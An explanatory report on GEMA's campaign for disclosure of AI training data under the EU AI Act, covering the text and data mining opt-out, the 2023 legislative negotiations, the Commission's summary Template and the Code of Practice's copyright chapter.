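# GEMA and the disclosure of AI training data under the EU AI Act

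## What GEMA is and why it wanted to know what AI models were trained on

GEMA is the German collecting society for musical works. A collecting society licenses works for many rightholders and passes the fees on to them. A rightholder is any person or company that owns copyright or a related right in a work. GEMA's members are composers, lyricists and music publishers, and its *Year 2025* reports 103,094 of them, up from 98,105 in 2024. In Germany, GEMA also represents more than two million rightholders from around the world, mostly through agreements with sister societies abroad. It handles rights in compositions and lyrics, while rights in recordings usually lie with labels and performers. From 2023, GEMA pressed the European Union to make AI companies disclose which works they train their models on.

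A songwriter cannot invoice every club, radio station and streaming service that plays a song. Members therefore hand their rights to GEMA, which sells each of these users a licence for its whole repertoire. GEMA reports that this brought in €1.34 billion in 2025, including €530 million from live and background music and €328 million from music and video on demand. After running costs of 14.1%, €1.15 billion was left to distribute. GEMA's *Trend in Distributions* puts the amount paid to members and other rightholders during the year at about €1.10 billion, including €268 million for online use.

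GEMA needs to know which works people played so that it can divide the money it collects. Concert organisers send it lists of works, and streaming services send play counts. Companies that copy songs to train AI models send no such records, and GEMA campaigned for an equivalent. However, concert organisers report because they have taken a licence, while most AI companies had no licence and disputed that they needed one.

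### The AI Act in brief

The AI Act is the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns safety and fundamental rights, and it sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Its duties apply to the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises these providers.

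The Commission's original draft of the AI Act contained no duty of transparency about copyright, as GEMA's Michael Duderstädt recalled in early 2024 in *AI Act kann nur erster wichtiger Schritt sein*. Lawmakers added one during the legislative process, which ended in a trilogue, the closed negotiation in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle the text of an EU law. Article 53 now obliges providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The Act gives rightholders no claim to payment, and it leaves whether training infringes copyright to copyright law.

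### The text and data mining exception

To train a model on a song, developers copy it into a data set, format it and process it during training and testing (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Without a licence, this is generally illegal unless an exception applies. In the EU, the exception that could apply is the one for text and data mining (TDM) in Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive. The directive broadly defines TDM as any automated method of analysing digital texts and data to extract information, such as patterns, trends or correlations (reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training*).

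Article 4 lets anyone with lawful access to works, including a commercial company, copy them for text and data mining and keep the copies only for as long as the mining requires. The exception does not apply if the rightholder has opted out by expressly reserving the use in an appropriate manner. Germany put the rule into section 44b of its Copyright Act, with a stricter condition for works published online. The directive mentions machine-readable means as an example of how to opt out for these works, whereas under section 44b the opt-out has no effect unless it is machine-readable. Scientific research has its own exception in Article 3, which rightholders cannot opt out of.

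GEMA has opted out for its whole repertoire, using a power its members had earlier assigned to it. GEMA states in its *Rechtevorbehaltserklärung*, a declaration dated December 2023, that it had already published the opt-out on its website after section 44b came into force, and that the opt-out also covers uses abroad under the law of the countries concerned.

GEMA does not run the radio sites and streaming services where people find the music, so a program can copy a song from a broadcaster's website without encountering an opt-out on GEMA's own pages. In *Text and data mining*, GEMA therefore tells broadcasters and online services that they must attach a machine-readable opt-out whenever they make its repertoire available. How well the opt-out works depends partly on how carefully those companies do this.

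GEMA opted out without conceding that it had to. In the declaration and on its website, it maintains that nobody has conclusively settled whether the exception covers generative AI training. Opting out still makes tactical sense, because it restores the exclusive right if the exception does apply. If the exception does not apply, a provider needs a licence whether or not the rightholder has opted out.

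*Like Company v Google*, the first case on generative AI to reach the EU's highest court, has since cast doubt on the broader of these two positions. A Hungarian operator of web portals sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the judges on 3 November 2026 that the TDM exception does, as a rule, permit the training of large language models. Szpunar also found in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that such training neither conflicts with the normal exploitation of works nor unreasonably prejudices rightholders, two tests that any copyright exception in the EU must pass. His opinion does not bind the court, which has yet to rule. If the judges follow it, GEMA will have only the opt-out to rely on, and it will matter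 a great deal whether a provider respected the opt-out, which usually only the provider knows.

### From disclosure to payment

Duderstädt called transparency a basic precondition for a fair market because, without it, authors cannot learn that someone has trained an AI system on their works. GEMA now demands that providers disclose both the content they train on and the legal safeguards covering its use. The argument is that a rightholder who does not know which works a provider copied cannot tell whether the provider respected an opt-out and cannot prove use in court. Without proof, the rightholder has little bargaining power, so the provider has no reason to take a licence or to pay.

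GEMA had reason to doubt that providers would volunteer the information. In October 2023, researchers at Stanford University scored ten leading developers on 100 indicators of transparency. The highest score was 54 and the average was 37. The indicators covered much more than training data, but the scores show how little the industry was publishing.

Checking whether a provider respected an opt-out is purely a matter of fact, but rightholders can hardly do it without disclosure. Besides the title of the work, they may need to know when the provider copied it, since the copying may predate the opt-out, and from where, since the exception requires lawful access. (The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the Munich regional court ruled against the music generator Suno in 2026 partly because Suno had got around YouTube's download restrictions.)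 Rightholders need disclosure to enforce an opt-out, but they can declare one without it, as GEMA did in advance for every work in its repertoire. Goldmedia's *AI and Music*, a study commissioned by GEMA and its French sister society SACEM, therefore goes too far when it says that rightholders must learn that their work is in use before they can opt out.

Whether a model was trained on particular works is also a question of fact that needs proof. In the Hungarian case, Szpunar found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained Gemini's models on Like Company's articles. Partly for that reason, he advised the court to declare the questions about training inadmissible, and he gave his view on them only for completeness.

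Without disclosure, a claimant can try to show that a work was used in training by getting the model to reproduce it. Goldmedia noted in 2024 that output was often the only way to prove this, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output*, describes claimants' position in much the same way. The method works for songs that a model has memorised closely enough to reproduce. If a song was used in training but never appears recognisably in the model's output, its author has no evidence, and most of GEMA's members may well be in that position.

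Disclosure can show that a provider used a song, but copyright law determines whether that use gives rise to a claim. Even if the provider disclosed every song it used, it would not have to pay for them if the text and data mining exception covers training and the opt-out was missing or invalid. The provider may also have trained its model outside the EU, in which case the parties can argue over which country's law applies.

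Licensing is the part of GEMA's argument that depends least on a list of works. GEMA licenses its entire repertoire to radio stations without knowing in advance what they will play, and it offers AI companies a licence on similar terms. A list would give GEMA leverage against a provider that denies having used the repertoire, and a basis for dividing the money among members. Payment need not depend on proof of training. Cornelißen reports that in November 2026 the German government proposed that providers should pay when their systems generate content in the EU, whether or not anyone can recognise a protected work in it. The proposal responds to the difficulty of proof that GEMA had complained about.

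### The Goldmedia study

GEMA's main evidence at the time was the study by Goldmedia, a research and consulting group, which GEMA and SACEM presented in Berlin on 30 January 2024. The negotiators had reached political agreement on the AI Act the month before, so the study came too late to help win the disclosure duty. GEMA could still use it to defend that duty in the final votes, and could use its figures to argue that the Act was only a first step.

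Goldmedia surveyed members of both societies online between 30 October and 20 November 2023 and received 15,073 responses. Among the findings:

- 95% agreed that AI providers should have to disclose when they use copyrighted works as training data, and 2% disagreed.
- 90% wanted providers to ask permission first, and 90% wanted rightholders to benefit financially.
- 35% had already used AI in their work, rising to 51% of those under 35.
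- 71% feared that AI could leave music creators unable to live from their work.
- Only 26% agreed that AI music was increasingly replacing music made by humans, while 38% disagreed.

About 15,000 of the two societies' roughly 290,000 members responded, a rate of 5.2%. Among GEMA's own members, the rate was 6.3%. Members chose whether to take part, and those with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to do so, a bias that a larger sample would not correct.

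Even so, the 95% probably reflects the direction of opinion across the membership, because disclosure would help members and cost them nothing. The result is worth showing for an organisation that claims to speak for its members. It is much less useful as a guide to legislation, because the question did not cover how detailed the disclosure should be, what it would cost providers or how to treat trade secrets. Somebody could agree with the statement and be content with a general summary, so the result does not show support for the work-level disclosure GEMA wanted, which would identify each protected work used in training.

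The 35% figure is less reliable. About 46% of respondents were 55 or older, and only a quarter of that group had used AI, so a different age mix would have changed the total. The figure also dates from 2023, so it does not measure musicians' use of AI today.

The study is best known for forecasting that generative AI would put up to 27% of music creators' revenues in Germany and France at risk by 2028. For each source of copyright income, such as streaming, television or background music in shops, Goldmedia estimated the share that AI-generated music would displace, using expert interviews, earlier research and the two societies' data for 2022. It then projected what creators would have earned without generative AI, assuming that income kept growing at its average rate from 2017 to 2022, and applied the estimated shares to that projection. This gave a loss of about €950 million in 2028, out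 of an implied total of roughly €3.5 billion, and a cumulative loss of €2.7 billion from 2023.

The 27% is a sum of expert judgements. In describing its method, Goldmedia gives the total but not the share it assumed for each kind of income, so an outsider cannot redo the sum. It also gives no probability for the result. The two organisations that paid for the forecast stood to gain from an alarming one. The figure could still be right, but it is better treated as a scenario than as a measurement. The forecast supports the case for payment but has little to do with disclosure. The predicted loss comes from AI music competing with human music, which would continue even if providers published every title they trained on and paid for every licence.

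GEMA's *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* reports a similar estimate from a later study, which put 24% of music creators' revenues at risk by 2028. CISAC, the international confederation to which GEMA and SACEM belong, commissioned the study. It has the same interest in the outcome as they do, so its figure only weakly confirms the earlier one.

GEMA's accounts so far show no sign of a loss on the scale Goldmedia forecast. The amount GEMA had available to distribute rose from €886 million in 2021 to about €1.15 billion in 2025. Income from live and background music grew from €502 million to €530 million between 2024 and 2025, although Goldmedia had named background music in commercial venues among the areas most exposed to AI. That figure also includes concerts, however, which could hide a fall in background music. Total income grew by only 0.4%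 in 2025, and GEMA named the advertising market and physical recordings as the weak spots, without mentioning AI. Rising income up to 2025 does not refute the forecast, because Goldmedia expected more than a third of the cumulative loss to fall in 2028 alone and measured the loss against a future without generative AI.

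## How the disclosure duty entered the AI Act in 2023

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. *Behind EU lawmakers’ challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, by Coulter and Mukherjee, reports that the 108-page draft used the word "chatbot" once and that its coverage of AI-generated content was mainly about deepfakes. As late as February 2023, Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members of the European Parliament in charge of the Act, did not plan to cover generative AI in any depth.

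By April, Tudorache had changed his mind. On 17 April, he and his co-lead, Brando Benifei, proposed that companies with generative AI systems should disclose any copyrighted material they had trained them on. The idea won support across party lines. Axel Voss, a German conservative, wanted companies to ask rightholders for permission first, but the group rejected this as too restrictive for a young industry. *EU proposes new copyright rules for generative AI* (Mukherjee and Foo, 2023) reported that some committee members had even wanted to ban training on copyrighted material. Parliament dropped these stronger rules and settled on disclosure.

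### Article 28b(4)

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The disclosure duty was in Article 28b(4)(c), which is marked as new in the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. It applied to providers of foundation models, the large models on which others build products, if the models were used to generate text, images, audio or video. They had to document their use of copyrighted training data and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary of the use of training data protected under copyright law".

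The article left unclear what the summary had to be sufficient for. A provider could have read it as requiring a list of websites, and a composer as requiring a list of songs. The article did not set a format or give rightholders a right to ask a provider for more.

Confining the duty to protected material was also a problem, because copyright arises automatically when somebody creates a work and there is no complete register of protected works. A provider with billions of files cannot easily tell which are protected or who owns them. In May 2023, Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act* called an earlier wording, which required only a summary, "impossible to comply with". Parliament then added "sufficiently detailed", which demanded more of providers without solving the problem. Turre's *The EU jeopardises copyright system in an artificial intelligence hysteria*,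 a commentary from a Finnish law firm, objected on principle that such rules were foreign to copyright doctrine and could harm the information society.

### What rightholders asked for next

Rightholders welcomed Parliament's text but asked for more. In July 2023, CISAC, the confederation GEMA belongs to, joined other organisations in an open letter to governments worldwide. In CISAC's *Global Creators and Performers Demand Creative Rights in AI Proliferation* (2023), they called for enough disclosure to allow traceability and licensing, and for a legal duty on AI companies to keep records.

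The most specific proposal came from the Initiative Urheberrecht, a German coalition of authors' and performers' associations. In September, its *Formulierungsvorschläge für den AI Act* (2023) proposed a replacement for Article 28b(4)(c). Providers would have had to publish a complete and current list of everything they used, instead of a summary, and identify each item, for example by its exact web address. They would also have needed prior permission and owed remuneration that rightholders could not waive.

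At a German Music Council conference on 20 October 2023, GEMA's Michael Duderstädt complained that the Act as it stood did nothing for creators, and called Parliament's proposed transparency duties the least creators could expect. *Tagung „Künstliche Intelligenz und Musik“ des Deutschen Musikrats* (von Zahn, 2023) reports that Marco-Alexander Breit of the German economics ministry, who also spoke there, agreed that AI systems would have to disclose their training data, but considered the Act the wrong place to settle how money flows through the value chain. He also warned that Europe would lose out if it was too restrictive while countries such as Japan allowed the use of artists' works.

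Four days later, GEMA and ten other organisations wrote to Breit. The co-signatories represented, among others, booksellers, record labels, music publishers, film producers, private broadcasters and the German football league. Their letter was published as *Stellungnahme zu den im Rahmen des AI Act diskutierten Transparenzregelungen* (2023), a statement of SPIO, the film industry's umbrella organisation. They asked the government to support transparency in the trilogue and to sharpen Article 28b(4) so that rightholders could identify exactly all the protected content providers used for training.

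This was a demand to disclose individual works, but the signatories did not specify a format, explain how a provider should recognise protected content or state whether the information should be public. They complained that AI providers profited from works without contributing to the cost of producing them, but did not ask for a right to remuneration.

### The Brussels event

On 15 November, with the negotiations stalled, GEMA made its case in Brussels at an evening event it hosted with Bavaria's representation to the EU. According to *AI Act*, GEMA's report of the event, its chief executive, Tobias Holzmüller, welcomed both Parliament's position and the latest proposals from the Council presidency. He warned that the dispute could leave generative AI effectively unregulated, and argued that anyone offering it in Europe must be able to explain what information they trained it on. A provider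 could do that without identifying every work, so Holzmüller asked for less in public than GEMA had asked of the ministry three weeks earlier.

Voss's permission rule had failed in April, and he now asked what the Act needed at a minimum so that authors could enforce their rights. He expected the timetable to be tight but believed everyone involved wanted to finish the Act. He added that the EU's rules must not lag behind the requirements the US President had recently set.

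Renate Nikolay, deputy director-general of the Commission department responsible for digital policy, was more reserved. She wanted to build on existing copyright law, including the opt-out from text and data mining, and to ensure that generative AI did not make opting out harder or impossible. She thought the AI Act could not settle every question and expected copyright to come up again under the next Commission. Her remarks suggested that the Commission preferred to pursue anything more ambitious than basic transparency through copyright law rather than the AI Act.

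### Germany, France and Italy

Within days of the event, the press obtained a joint paper in which Germany, France and Italy opposed statutory rules for foundation models. They preferred "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), with no sanctions at first (Euractiv, 2023).

The three governments argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself, because the risks arise in use. TechInformed reported that developers would publish model cards, which give information about each model. The governments also objected to imposing untested norms, and Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) described the codes as an interim solution. Critics saw industrial policy behind this position, which Verfassungsblog (2023) attributed to pressure from two European developers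 of foundation models, Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France. Protecting young European companies from American competitors is a legitimate aim, and Breit had made a similar case in October.

The argument for regulating only applications is reasonable for safety, because the same model may be harmless in a game and dangerous in a hospital, and regulators often can't judge the risk until they know the use. The argument works badly for copyright, because developers copy works while they build a model, before anybody applies it. If the Act had covered only applications, it would have missed the conduct that GEMA wanted to uncover.

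GEMA and the same ten co-signatories responded on 21 November with a paper that repeated most of the October letter word for word. In SPIO's *Positionierung zu den im Rahmen des AI Act diskutierten Transparenzregelungen* (2023), they again called for exact identification of all protected content. They now also wanted the Act to oblige both providers and developers to document their use of such content, and rejected the reported agreement between the three governments as inappropriate.

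Parliament's text already required providers to "document" their use of protected training data. The signatories' version of this duty also covered developers and gave the records a clearer purpose. Including developers mattered because the company that trains a model is not always the one that sells it in Europe.

The signatories based their argument against codes of conduct on the case of Ed Newton-Rex, who had just resigned as a vice-president of the AI company Stability AI. They took his case to show that self-imposed codes are not enough because companies can interpret them too differently. The case is weak evidence for this, since Newton-Rex left because he disagreed with his employer's view that training on copyrighted works was fair use under US law, a dispute about a statute rather than a code. A better argument would have been that, without sanctions, a provider that would rather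 keep its training data secret has little reason to disclose it.

### The December deal

On 8 December 2023, after 38 hours of talks, negotiators reached a provisional agreement that kept the disclosure duty. Music organisations had feared that the duty would be weakened, and both GEMA and IFPI, the record industry's global association, welcomed the outcome, according to Complete Music Update's *Music industry cautiously welcomes outcome of last week's EU AI Act talks* (2023).

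Holzmüller called the result a step in the right direction that needed further sharpening "on a technical level". In the statement published by GEMA, he called for providers to submit detailed evidence of their training content, which he said "other major legal systems such as the US" had managed to require.

The comparison with the US is wrong, because no federal law at the time required AI companies to disclose the works they trained on. Holzmüller may have been thinking of President Biden's executive order of October 2023, to which Voss had presumably referred in Brussels. That order required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests and security measures to the federal government, but it gave rightholders no evidence about their works. California did not pass its law on training-data transparency, AB 2013, until 2024, and it requires only a high-level summary of data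 sets. The French government's advisory council on copyright annexed the law to a report on the EU summary (CSPLA, 2024).

In BDZV's *Einigung zum KI-Gesetz der EU* (2023), the newspaper and magazine publishers' associations BDZV and MVFP called the deal a disappointment for media and creative workers. GESAC, the umbrella body of European authors' societies, to which GEMA belongs, took a view closer to Holzmüller's. Its *EU policymakers reach agreement on the AI Act* (2023) welcomed "minimum transparency obligations" but urged caution until the institutions had made them concrete.

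These differences mattered little once the whole Act was at risk. On 26 January 2024, GEMA, BDZV, MVFP and dozens of other organisations asked the German government to approve the text at a meeting of member states on 2 February. In the Initiative Urheberrecht's *AI Act* (2024), they called the compromise the absolute minimum of protection for creators. Even the disappointed publishers preferred a weak duty to none. Duderstädt wrote that the member states approved the Act in early February after difficult negotiations.

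### What the final Act requires

Article 53(1) gives providers of general-purpose AI models two duties on copyright. Point (c) requires them to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, for identifying and respecting opt-outs. Point (d) requires them to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", following a template from the AI Office. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties but not from these two. Both points are unchanged in the July 2026 consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, although the EU had by then amended other parts of the Act.

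The duty of disclosure now covers all training content, whether or not copyright protects it. In *A first look at the copyright relevant parts*, on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, the policy researcher Paul Keller considered this a clear improvement because providers no longer had to separate protected works from the rest, a task he thought unworkable. His objection applies equally to the request by GEMA and its co-signatories for all *protected* content to be identified. It has less force against the list of all content that the Initiative Urheberrecht wanted, which a provider could partly compile from the addresses its software had visited. But GEMA could not learn from a list of web addresses which compositions the files contained, and competitors would see from it how a provider selects its data.

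The recitals, which explain an EU law without creating duties of their own, show how little detail the legislators had in mind:

- The copyright policy should apply wherever in the world the provider trained its model, according to the European Commission's *Recital 106*. As Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* points out, this passage refers to the policy and not to the summary. That gap probably matters little, since any provider that places a model on the EU market must summarise its training content anyway.
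- The summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", under *Recital 107*, with due regard for trade secrets. A provider can, for example, list its main data sets and describe other sources in narrative form.
- The AI Office should check that providers have a policy and a summary, but without a "work-by-work assessment" of whether the training data complies with copyright, according to the European Commission's *Recital 108*.

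Recital 107 changed after Holzmüller called for technical sharpening. In the draft Keller quoted in December, the summary was to be "comprehensive". The final text has the weaker "generally comprehensive", but it also states that the summary's purpose is to help parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, exercise and enforce their rights. Rightholders could later cite that purpose when arguing about the template.

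Point (c) also had a drawback for GEMA. It requires providers to respect opt-outs under the text and data mining exception, which implies that the exception covers AI training. GEMA had refused to concede this. Keller thought the provision should end the debate over whether the exception applies.

Rightholders made several other demands during 2023, and those of a coalition that included GESAC went further on enforcement than GEMA's two joint texts. GESAC's *AI Act and use of copyright-protected content in AI systems* asked for detailed records that rightholders could consult, and for a presumption that a provider that kept no such records had used the content in question.

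| Demand | Who made it | Result in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of training content in some form | Parliament, GEMA and many others | Public summary |
| Identification of every protected work | GEMA and its co-signatories; Initiative Urheberrecht | Not included |
| Detailed records for rightholders | GESAC and its co-signatories | Technical documentation, but for authorities only on request |
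| Presumption of use | GESAC and its co-signatories | Not included |
| Permission before training | Voss; Initiative Urheberrecht | Policy to respect opt-outs |
| Right to remuneration | Initiative Urheberrecht | Not included |

### How much GEMA contributed

Duderstädt wrote in 2024 that GEMA had followed the legislative process closely and had campaigned in Berlin and Brussels for transparency duties in the text. This is accurate, but it does not show that GEMA caused the duties to be included. Parliament had adopted Article 28b(4) four months before the October letter. GEMA may have lobbied members privately in the spring. Turre blamed strong lobbying by rightholders for the article but gave no evidence specific to GEMA.

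Matthias Hornschuh, spokesman for the Initiative Urheberrecht (Authors' Rights Initiative), made a rival claim at the October conference. He said that the initiative's April 2023 statement, one of the first from the cultural sector, had helped to improve the draft. In that statement, *Authors and Performers Call for Safeguards Around Generative AI* (2023), 43 guilds and unions called for full transparency about training material. But they published it on 19 April, two days after Tudorache and Benifei made their proposal. The statement may have influenced the wording that members worked out over the following week, but it cannot have prompted the proposal.

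GEMA had a better chance to influence the outcome in the autumn, when the duty could still have been dropped. The October letter went to the right government, since Germany was one of three that wanted to replace binding rules with codes. Germany took that position despite the letter, and by the time it gave it up, many others had objected too. AI experts, for example, had written to the government on 28 November to warn against dropping foundation models from the Act, a concern that went well beyond copyright. The codes survived, but only as one way for providers to show that they meet their legal duties.

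GEMA, as part of a large coalition, probably helped keep the disclosure duty in the Act. There is no sign that it made the duty more detailed.

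## What the Template and the Code of Practice require, and how GEMA judged them

Article 53 left the level of detail in the training-data summary to the AI Office. GEMA published its own standard in November 2024 in its AI Charter, ten principles for generative AI. Under the fourth principle, it should be clear which specific works a provider has used for training. Providers should also have to find out which content they may use freely and ask collecting societies for licences. The eighth principle would apply EU rules to anyone who offers AI systems in the EU, wherever they train them.

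The duty to ask would reverse the text and data mining exception, which relies on opt-outs. The Charter leaves open whether providers should disclose works to the public, to rightholders or only to an authority. Confidential disclosure would answer much of the objection about trade secrets.

GEMA asked for less in Berlin, in an entry in the German parliament's lobby register first made on 14 June 2024. *Generative Künstliche Intelligenz* (2024) called on the federal government to make the AI market more transparent, make opting out simple and effective, and encourage licensing, but it did not mention individual works. GEMA also lobbied in Brussels, where its members discussed AI in January 2025 with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, according to GEMA's *always on tour. AS AN AGENT OF CREATIVITY*.

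### The Template

The European Commission published the Template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty took effect. More than 430 respondents had taken part in a consultation the year before, and 111 organisations and other stakeholders later commented on a preliminary version. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form and the reasoning behind it.

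The first part of the form identifies the provider and the model and gives the approximate amount of training data. For audio, the provider ticks one of three boxes: under 10,000 hours, 10,000 to a million hours, or more than a million. These bands reveal little, as Maynard found in *Grok 4.5 AI Act training data* that Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and a small open model all fell into the top band for text.

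The second part covers the sources of the data:

| Source | What the provider must disclose | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public data sets | Name of each large data set, with a link if available; general description of the others | Individual works |
| Data licensed from rightholders | Whether it has such licences, and for which type of content, such as audio | Licensors and works |
| Other private data sets | Names of the main ones if publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names that are not publicly known |
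| Websites crawled by or for the provider | Name, purpose and behaviour of the crawler; dates; types of site; the top 10% of domains | The other 90% of domains; addresses of individual pages |
| User data | Whether it trained on prompts or on data from its other services, with a general description of those services | Details of what users supplied |
| Synthetic data | Names of any general-purpose models on the market that generated it; information about other models used | The individual outputs |

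A public data set counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data used for one type of content. Providers rank domains by the amount of content they took from each. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

In the third part, providers describe how they respected opt-outs and what they did to keep illegal content out of the training data. The summary covers every stage of training, but not material that a finished model only looks up to answer a question.

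The Commission rejected work-level disclosure, reasoning that details of specific works would go beyond the "summary" that Article 53 requires. Under the recitals, that summary need only be generally comprehensive. This is a fair reading, since a list of every work is hard to call a summary. But the 10% threshold was not required by the text, and the Commission could have required a list of all domains without requiring the titles of works.

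### A lyric on one website

Suppose a large provider crawls a million domains and copies a song lyric from a small fan site. Its summary must list the 100,000 domains that supplied the most content. The fan site ranks 400,000th, so it does not appear. The songwriter can learn from the summary what the crawler was called, when it ran, what kinds of site it visited and how the provider handled opt-outs, but not whether the provider copied the lyric.

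If the lyric had been on a large lyrics portal ranked 5,000th, the summary would name the portal. (A start-up could leave it out, because its list may stop at 1,000.) The songwriter would know that the provider had trained on material from the portal, but not whether it had used the page with the lyric. But if GEMA represents thousands of the songs on the portal, it can reasonably infer that the provider used some of them, even if it cannot say which.

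The provider might instead have obtained the lyric from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use. The Template treats this as a public data set, so the provider has to name the archive but not the domains in it. The songwriter may still learn more in this case, because anybody can search the archive's index for a web address if they know which of its periodic snapshots the provider used. A match would show that the page was in the archive, though the provider could have filtered it out before training.

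For domains missing from the list, the Commission recommends that providers tell rightholders on request whether they trained on protected content from a given domain, but providers are free to refuse. The songwriter would also have to know which sites carried the lyric, and popular lyrics appear on a great many sites.

### The Code's copyright chapter

The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its copyright chapter fleshes out the duty to have a copyright policy, and signatories commit to five measures:

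- **Policy.** They draw up a copyright policy, keep it up to date and assign responsibility for it within the company. The Code encourages them to publish a summary.
- **Lawful access.** Their crawlers do not get around paywalls and other technical barriers, and they avoid websites that European courts or authorities have identified as persistent commercial infringers.
- **Opt-outs.** Their crawlers obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator tells crawlers what they may not visit, and other suitable machine-readable signals. Signatories also publish information about their crawlers.
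- **Output.** They take proportionate technical steps to stop their models from reproducing protected training content unlawfully, and prohibit infringing uses in their terms.
- **Complaints.** They name a contact for rightholders and deal with complaints about breaches of the chapter within a reasonable time.

None of these measures requires a provider to identify works or seek a licence. The measure on opt-outs comes closest to what GEMA wanted, but like GEMA's own opt-out, it depends on the website's operator. Anthropic, for example, tells site owners to put the instruction in a robots.txt file on every subdomain they want to protect. The company has also recognised another machine-readable signal since 30 October 2026.

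The measures on access and opt-outs apply to crawling by the provider or on its behalf. The final chapter has no separate measure for data sets compiled by third parties, such as Common Crawl, so the Code gives rightholders few commitments to hold a provider to when it uses them. The provider must still have a policy for complying with copyright law, and the Template requires it to describe the opt-out signals its suppliers honoured, where applicable.

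### The coalition statements

Rightholders had objected to the Code while independent experts were still drafting it. On 28 March 2025, a coalition declared in European Visual Artists' *Joint statement by a coalition of authors, performers and other rightsholders* (2025) that "No Code would be better than the fundamentally flawed third draft". The signatories complained that providers often had to make only "reasonable efforts" to comply, that the draft weakened checks on third-party data sets, and that robots.txt was the only opt-out signal providers had to honour. The draft also did not require providers to disclose whether they respected opt-outs, and it set up a complaints procedure without requiring them to resolve complaints.

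The coalition claimed that useful disclosure would take "little technical or financial effort", but offered no evidence. The claim may be true for a list of domains, but it is much less plausible for a list of songs, because works and their owners are hard to identify.

The drafters met some of these objections. Signatories of the final Code must exclude known piracy sites, whereas the third draft had asked for reasonable efforts to do so. They must also act on complaints. But the result on third-party data sets was worse for rightholders.

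The coalition also objected to the finished package. In IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), dated 30 July, it rejected any claim that the Code was balanced or that the Template would deliver sufficient transparency as "simply untrue" and "a betrayal of the EU AI Act's objectives". It called on the Commission to revise the package, and on Parliament and the member states to challenge how it had been produced. Shoosmiths' *EU Releases Template for AI Training Data Transparency* (2025) reports that Burak Özgen, deputy general manager of GESAC, also criticised the Template's lack of detail.

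GEMA, a national society, signed neither statement. The signatories were European and international organisations, so its absence does not suggest that it disagreed. GESAC and CISAC signed both, as did BIEM, the international organisation of societies that license the reproduction of songs.

### GEMA's verdict and the problem of music generators

In its annual report for 2025, GEMA says it criticised the package "as part of a broad coalition". GEMA complains that the package fails to create transparency, leaves out many AI tools entirely, and gives AI companies neither an incentive nor a binding duty to deal with creators.

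GEMA's first complaint is right about works but too broad about everything else, because the name of a large data set or a list of 100,000 domains gives rightholders information they did not have before. The third complaint is accurate, but Article 53 contains no duty to negotiate and the Commission could not have created one through the Template. On that point, GEMA's objection is really to the AI Act and copyright law.

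The second complaint matters most for music. Under the Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025, a model counts as general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if its training used more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. Even then, it does not qualify if it can perform only a narrow set of tasks well.

Music is not on that list, so a model that produces only instrumental music does not meet the criterion, however large it is. A model that also generates singing is a harder case because sung lyrics are language in audio form, though its provider could argue that making songs is a narrow task. The criterion is only indicative, so the AI Office could decide otherwise, but under the present guidelines a pure music generator probably has no duty to publish a summary.

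Researchers who track the summaries seem to have reached a similar view. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, does not list the music generators Suno or Udio among the models that have a summary or should have one. The list is preliminary and unofficial. If this view is correct, the disclosure duty applies to ChatGPT, which produces music as a sideline at most, but not to the products that compete most directly with GEMA's members.

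### The case for the package

The Commission defends the Template mainly on the ground that it protects trade secrets. According to the Commission's notice, the Template requires more detail about data that is already public than about private sources, and providers need not reveal the exact mix of their data. It requires little about licensed data because the rightholders are parties to the contracts and already know about the use.

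This is a serious objection to a public list of sources, but a weaker one to confidential disclosure to a trusted body. *Update on AI & Copyright?*, by the German digital industry association Bitkom, objects that such a body would become a target for attackers and that secrets could leak, but accepts that the mechanism would not be impossible.

Bitkom argues more broadly that the rules need time to work. They took effect only in August 2025, and Bitkom considers it premature to demand changes before anybody can judge the rules. It adds that itemised disclosure is not feasible for some third-party data sets and would burden small companies most. In its view, rightholders also make too little use of the options they already have. They can look for their website in the list of domains, search the data sets a provider names, complain to the AI Office, or test a model's output for traces of their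 work.

This was a reasonable position in 2025, but most of the steps depend on how well providers fill in the form. A rightholder can look for a domain only if the provider has listed some. Complaining may also achieve less than Bitkom implies, because the AI Office can demand documents but does not check individual works.

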